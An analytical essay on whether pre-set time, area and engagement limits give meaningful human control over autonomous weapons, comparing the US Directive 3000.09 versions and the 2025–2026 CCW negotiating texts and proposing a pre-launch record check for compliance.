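Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller need not be close to the attack in space or time. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing, and derive both from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their actions.

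A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must be able to behave differently if the circumstances are different. For example, it would have to register whether children were present at the target and change its behaviour if they were. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

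An area limit meets the tracking condition for only some of a commander's reasons. If he draws the boundary to exclude a town he wants to spare, the weapon stays out of the town, and if he had drawn it elsewhere, the weapon would have stayed out of a different area. But inside the boundary, the weapon attacks a matching vehicle whether or not children are standing beside it. It therefore does not track his reason to avoid harming children, even on a day when no children are there.

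Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that designers can also meet the condition by arranging the surroundings so that difficult situations do not arise, for example by giving self-driving cars lanes that cyclists cannot enter. By this reasoning, a weapon that cannot recognise children may still be under control in a place that children cannot reach. This is probably the most promising defence of pre-set limits, and it depends almost entirely on where the weapon operates.

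The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a commander who knowingly launched a weapon can be responsible for its strike even if nobody could have stopped it.

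Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with Roorda here, because they doubt that existing procedures ensure this understanding. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could deactivate it immediately. Staff can never immediately deactivate a weapon that has no link.

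The understanding can also be split between people. Programmers may know the weapon's weaknesses but think the commander is responsible for its use. The commander may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each then meets only half of the condition. Something like this happened with Patriot, whose testers knew of a weakness that the crews' training didn't cover.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say how reliably a system must respond to reasons, so two people can disagree about whether the same weapon meets the tracking condition. They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may be fully in control of it. So even if pre-set limits do amount to human control, using the weapon may still be unacceptable.

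### One munition, three missions

A hypothetical munition has no radio and a single warhead. It can stay in the air for a week, and it attacks whatever matches its profile of enemy vehicles and warships.

In the first mission, an officer has identified an enemy warship on an empty sea, and the munition has one minute to find and strike it. In the second, it has an hour to search 10 square kilometres of countryside with ordinary traffic. In the third, it has a week to search a province. The authors discussed above do not consider these three missions, so the table applies their reasoning to them.

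| View | One minute, one ship | One hour, 10 km² | One week, a province |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution argument | Control | Control | Control |
| Five levels of control | Control, since a person selected the ship | No control | No control |
| Targeting process | Control | Only if staff know what is in the area | Very little control |
| Tracking and tracing | Control | Only if the surroundings keep civilians away | No control |
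| Dignity | Weak objection | Stronger objection | Strongest objection |

The substitution argument gives the same answer in all three cases, because a province and a week are still limits, but that answer is hard to accept. A province of 10,000 square kilometres with 4 civilian vehicles per square kilometre contains 40,000 civilian vehicles. If the munition misidentifies one in 200, about 200 would match its target profile. If the province also contains 100 enemy vehicles and the munition recognises 90, its one strike has about a 69% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, assuming it is equally likely to meet any of the 290 matches first.

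Those who think pre-set limits amount to human control will say that the limits have to be tight enough. The natural standard is that the commander must be able to judge everything the weapon might strike. On that standard, control comes from the commander's judgement, and the limits only make that judgement possible.

Under the five-level scheme, human control ends between the ship case and the countryside case, because in the latter a program chooses the target and nobody can approve the choice. Ekelhof would judge mainly by how much of the targeting process still applies. Staff can study 10 square kilometres and keep the information current for an hour, but they cannot check a province and expect the results to hold for a week. She might say that some control remains even then, because people chose the province and the profile, but her account gives no clear point at which control becomes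 too little.

Tracking fails in the countryside as soon as civilians can drive into the search area, because the munition does not respond to their arrival. Tracing fails slightly later, since a well-informed commander may understand what could happen in an hour on a few roads, but nobody could seriously claim to understand everything the munition might meet in a week. The dignity objection grows more gradually. The officer who attacks the warship has decided about that ship and its crew, while the commander of the week-long search has decided about people who may not have entered the province yet.

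No exact duration separates acceptable missions from unacceptable ones. If a one-minute mission is acceptable, one of 61 seconds can hardly be unacceptable, and the same goes for each further second up to a week. A week can still be too long, just as night differs from day without a precise boundary between them. Governments that want a rule will have to pick a somewhat arbitrary number, as they did for cluster munitions.

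Any such number would be a rough substitute for what the commander knows. A minute over a crowded market is a much tighter limit than an hour over 10 square kilometres of empty desert, but the commander of the desert mission has a far better idea of what his weapon might hit.

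## What governments require

The American directive on autonomous weapons and the draft that governments discussed at the United Nations in December 2025 both call for limits, but neither specifies a number of minutes, kilometres or engagements. They leave the size of the limits to whoever uses the weapon.

### The American directive in 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it in 2023. The table compares the two versions on the points that matter most for engagement limits.

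| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing, training and doctrine must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon behaves as required | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Bounds on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the engagement, or seek human input before continuing | End the engagement, or obtain operator input before continuing |
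| If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link | It must not select new targets | No specific rule |

The area limit fills a gap in the 2012 wording. A munition could have finished its attack on time but 40 kilometres from where the commander wanted it and still met this particular requirement.

Replacing "seek" with "obtain" is a smaller change, but it clarifies what a weapon must do when it has lost contact. A drone that transmits a request nobody receives has sought input but not obtained it, so under the newer wording it has to break off. The 2012 text was probably intended to mean the same thing, but the newer wording leaves less room for argument.

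The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" seems to weaken the requirement, but it is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will behave as required. However, the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. After 60 trials without an error, the highest error rate that testers could not rule out would mean a 68% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle on the tightly limited mission described earlier. After 600 such trials, the corresponding figure would be 11%. The 2023 text makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it contains no thresholds.

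The 2023 version of the directive no longer explicitly requires designers of semi-autonomous weapons to plan for a lost link. This matters less than it may seem, because a drone that picks new targets after losing contact is an autonomous weapon by the directive's definition and would normally need senior approval under both the 2012 and 2023 versions.

A more serious weakness is that both versions of the directive require the weapon to finish its engagements within bounds "consistent with commander and operator intentions" but do not require the commander to set tight bounds. If he intends a week-long search of a whole province, a weapon that searches the province for a week and then stops complies with the directive. The law of war and his rules of engagement still bind him separately.

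Neither version of the directive mentions the number of engagements, so a limit on that number would have to count as one of the "operational constraints" in the 2023 text. Both versions also exclude mines, so the directive would not apply to a weapon like the CAPTOR, for which pre-set limits work unusually well.

The Department of Defense also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it expressly rejects achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. This is a reasonable position for an army, but it means that the option of not attacking, which remains open when no other control is available, plays little part in the directive.

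### Who checks the limits before a weapon enters service

Apart from supervised missile defence and a few similar exempt uses, most autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, three senior officials must verify that the design keeps engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intent, and that it accounts for risks to non-targets. Before the weapon enters service, senior officials check its testing, training and safety features. The second review does not repeat the check on time and area, although testing the weapon under realistic conditions ought to reveal a drone that ignores its boundary.

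These reviews can set rough limits on what a commander may do. An approved weapon needs a new review if the military wants to use it against substantially different targets or in a substantially different environment. Commanders must also use it in line with its design, testing and certification. For example, the military could not take a weapon approved for attacking warships in the open ocean, give it a new target profile and use it over a town without another review. But the officials review each type of weapon rather than each mission, so they would not see the area that someone marks on a map for a particular attack.

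The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, and any one of four senior officials may request a waiver. In 2012, the Department of Defense expressly excluded the legal review from such waivers. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, though another paragraph still requires legal reviews. A waiver leaves the basic policy on time and area in place, so the weapon must still break off an engagement when it cannot keep to its limits, but the senior officials may not have checked that it will.

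### A revision and a new command

In June 2026, the Pentagon ordered a further revision of the directive, due within 90 days. It is unclear whether the new version has appeared or how it would affect the limits. The April 2026 targeting doctrine that Bloomberg described refers to completely autonomous systems, which suggests some pressure to loosen the limits. But such doctrine guides planning and does not cancel a rule that these systems must break off engagements outside their limits.

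The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission includes building uncrewed forces quickly and on a large scale, and the Pentagon wants it to have some of the powers of a military service. The 2023 directive makes the services, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing weapons properly. If the new command develops its own weapons, someone will have to decide whether it has the same responsibility.

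### Limits in the UN drafts

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that also contains the 1996 rules on mines. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the treaty's members, works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed the latest agreement.

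Limits are not new in these talks. The group's 2023 report already called for limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations, as summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising as governments commented. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists measures through which governments should ensure human judgement and control:

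- Commanders operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning while in use.
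- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Users keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

This list covers nearly everything in the proposal for pre-set limits, including a fail-safe default. But the items are only examples, and the word "should" makes all of them recommendations. The draft does flatly prohibit using a weapon whose effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires, and it recommends the limits as ways to meet that requirement.

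Read literally, the measure's "and/or" lets a government choose between a remote off-switch and an onboard mechanism. A drone with only the off-switch would comply, but it would keep attacking if jamming cut the link. The ICRC is stricter and insists on an onboard mechanism for weapons that are out of contact.

Under the draft's provisional wording, an autonomous weapon also remains one even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. In den Bosch stated the group's understanding of the later wording at a meeting on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic UN transcript. A weapon can fall outside the category if the people planning an attack have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but not if they have approved only a class of targets and the weapon decides which objects belong to it.

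The UN wording closely resembles the American distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. However, it depends on what a system can do, and the UN group did not adopt proposals to define systems by their purpose or main function. The American exemption from senior review depends partly on how the military intends to use a weapon. A machine gun with an automatic firing option that its owner promises never to switch on could therefore fit the UN description but escape the American review.

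### What happened to the limits in 2026

In den Bosch circulated a new draft in July 2026. The ICRC urged governments to keep the draft's prohibitions and the four practical measures attached to its requirement for human judgement and control. The December draft had five such measures. The July draft dropped the restriction to military objects, and probably the defined perimeter too, since both had been in the same item. But it added a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and it called for testing in realistic and variable environments.

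The next version came on the morning of 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left. In den Bosch explained each change, and the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows how important the choice of verbs was. He removed a paragraph because some governments would not accept "shall", which they regarded as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations they already had. Austria said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing and other matters. Elsewhere, he replaced a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon with a duty to ensure that they are able to understand it.

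Governments adopted the report the following night. They had officially stopped the clock, so in den Bosch dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of the 5th. The campaigners welcomed several parts of the text, including its description of autonomous weapons, its affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and its restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. They also listed what the final version had lost:

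- Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.
- References to design and development.
- Ethical considerations.
- International law beyond IHL.

The loss of predictability and reliability affects limits directly, because even a commander who sets tight limits cannot judge the risk without a reliable misidentification rate. The adopted report requires that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances, according to in den Bosch's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. But understanding effects depends on predictability and reliability, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots pointed out in March. People can also understand that a weapon is unreliable, and whether anyone may then use it depends on the separate prohibition on effects that people cannot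 anticipate and limit.

It is less clear whether the adopted report kept the limits. In den Bosch said on 3 September that one measure was essentially the language of the 2023 report, with clarification added to make it operational. He probably meant the list of limits, since the 2023 report contained one. But in describing the adopted report, neither he nor Human Rights Watch says whether it kept or cut limits on target types, duration, area or number of engagements, though he does mention measures on how people exercise control. Panama complained that the report lacked some of the practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, which suggests that governments weakened or removed part of the list. Only the report's text can settle the question. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

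There is better evidence about the rule that a weapon may not change its own mission parameters. Turkey gave its interpretation of the paragraph a few hours before the report's adoption, so the rule was still in the draft late on 4 September. But when governments met again the following week, France listed limits on such changes among the elements missing from the report. The most likely explanation is that negotiators dropped the rule that evening, though France may have meant only that the remaining wording was inadequate. If they did drop it, the loss is serious, because a weapon that can change its own limits is not bound by them.

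Turkey listed paragraphs in which it had found the word "must", and the paragraph containing the control measures was not among them. The list was not meant to be complete, but the omission is consistent with the December draft, in which governments "should" set limits but were not required to.

### Does control have to be constant?

In den Bosch asked governments in March 2025 whether direct control was necessary, as Human Rights Watch (2025) recalled at a later consultation. The adopted report apparently does not answer this central question, and the governments that accepted the report interpret it in different ways.

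Turkey was the most explicit that references to control do not require "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use or create any standard beyond existing IHL. It also maintained that the paragraph on mission parameters allows weapons to act autonomously within parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. This is very close to the substitution argument, but Turkey was interpreting what governments had agreed to, not making a claim about what makes control adequate. Turkey opposes using the text as the basis for a binding treaty.

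Italy said that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". By that description, a commander who sets limits before launch could well count as exercising control, though Italy did not mention limits.

The wording may have changed. In December, the draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September, Turkey and the United States were both referring to "control and human judgment". Read literally, "human" now describes only the judgement, so a runtime monitor might supply the control. The word order is weak evidence of a change in meaning, since Human Rights Watch and France still describe the result as human control, but a government that wanted a looser reading could cite it.

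Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with international humanitarian law, but thinks each country should decide how to exercise that control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. A Russian commander would therefore have to set engagement limits in advance only where Russia decided that existing law required them.

The United States wanted the text to state existing law accurately and to distinguish it from anything that was not law. Under that approach, a cap on engagements could hardly be more than recommended practice, because international humanitarian law (IHL) contains no general cap. Human Rights Watch names the United States and Russia among the countries that weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. American diplomats later called the section on control and human judgement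 a critical advance, and said the group needed more time to discuss how IHL applies and when governments should review modified weapons.

Austria, on the opposite side, told the September meeting that humans "must always remain in control" of autonomous weapons and that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. It did not say whether limits set before launch would be enough. Read literally, "always" would seem to rule out fifteen minutes without contact, but Austria could also have meant that people must control the use of these weapons in general.

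The ICRC wants binding limits on these weapons but does not ask for constant direct control either. It asked governments to restore the restriction to targets that are military objectives by nature and to add a ban on weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots similarly wants all provisions that prevent harm to become legal requirements. *Machines should not decide on life and death*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, supports turning the limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and scale into full legal rules. These groups treat limits as part of meaningful human control, but not necessarily as sufficient for it.

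### Two more years

Support for negotiating a treaty grew during 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 CCW members. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 CCW members. That is about 55% of the CCW's membership, but the CCW works by consensus, so a majority cannot force a decision.

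Before the CCW's Review Conference in November, Austria warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. Switzerland agreed that "more of the same" would not be enough, although it was open to an arrangement with both binding and non-binding parts. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. India also preferred further discussion, with time for governments to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. France could have accepted a mandate to negotiate but acknowledged that others could not.

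The Review Conference gave governments two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The new mandate goes somewhat further than the old one, under which the group only formulated elements that an instrument might contain. The work could still end in a political declaration, and a commander could then ignore the limits without breaking any new legal rule.

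### Numbers, and a way to check them

Even the December draft would have left governments to decide how long a limited duration is. Governments have agreed on figures before, in the 1996 protocol on mines. A single figure for autonomous weapons would be too strict for an empty sea and too lax for a town, but governments could agree on separate ceilings for different settings, or require commanders to get a superior's approval before exceeding a national limit.

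Inspectors would also need a way to check compliance with a numerical limit. They can count the submunitions in a shell, but a drone's search area is a setting that someone enters before launch. Taking the drone apart a month later would not show what the setting had been, and a loitering munition usually destroys itself and its memory.

The drafts leave checking compliance almost entirely to the government that used the weapon. The December text required effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken IHL. In September, in den Bosch cut back a paragraph in the part on responsibility so that it would not interfere in countries' internal matters. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data. The United States proposed that governments voluntarily exchange information about their practice. This could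 build some trust, but a government that had set reckless limits would be unlikely to disclose them. The American directive requires technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, but it gives outsiders no right to inspect them.

A workable check would probably begin with a record made before launch. An army could be required to save each mission's limits in a file, along with the activation time and the name of the person who authorised them. It could give an outside body the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the file also contained a long random number, the code would reveal almost nothing about the contents. If the weapon later destroyed a bus, investigators could ask for the file, compute its fingerprint and confirm that nobody had rewritten it after the event.

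Investigators could then compare the file with the wreck. If the bus burned at 10:40, two kilometres outside the search area, and the search was supposed to end at 10:30, the weapon broke both its time limit and its area limit. They could establish this without seeing the weapon's software. To check the target profile and find out why the weapon mistook a bus for an armoured vehicle, they would need the recognition software and probably the training data, which Turkey has said governments need not hand over.

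The fingerprint would also leave armies some ways to cheat. An army could deposit a file with a small search area and load a larger one into the drone, and investigators would discover this only if the drone attacked something outside the declared area. An army could also declare an area so large that no strike would fall outside it. That would at least put the commander's choice on record, but a court could call it a breach only if governments had agreed on a maximum size.
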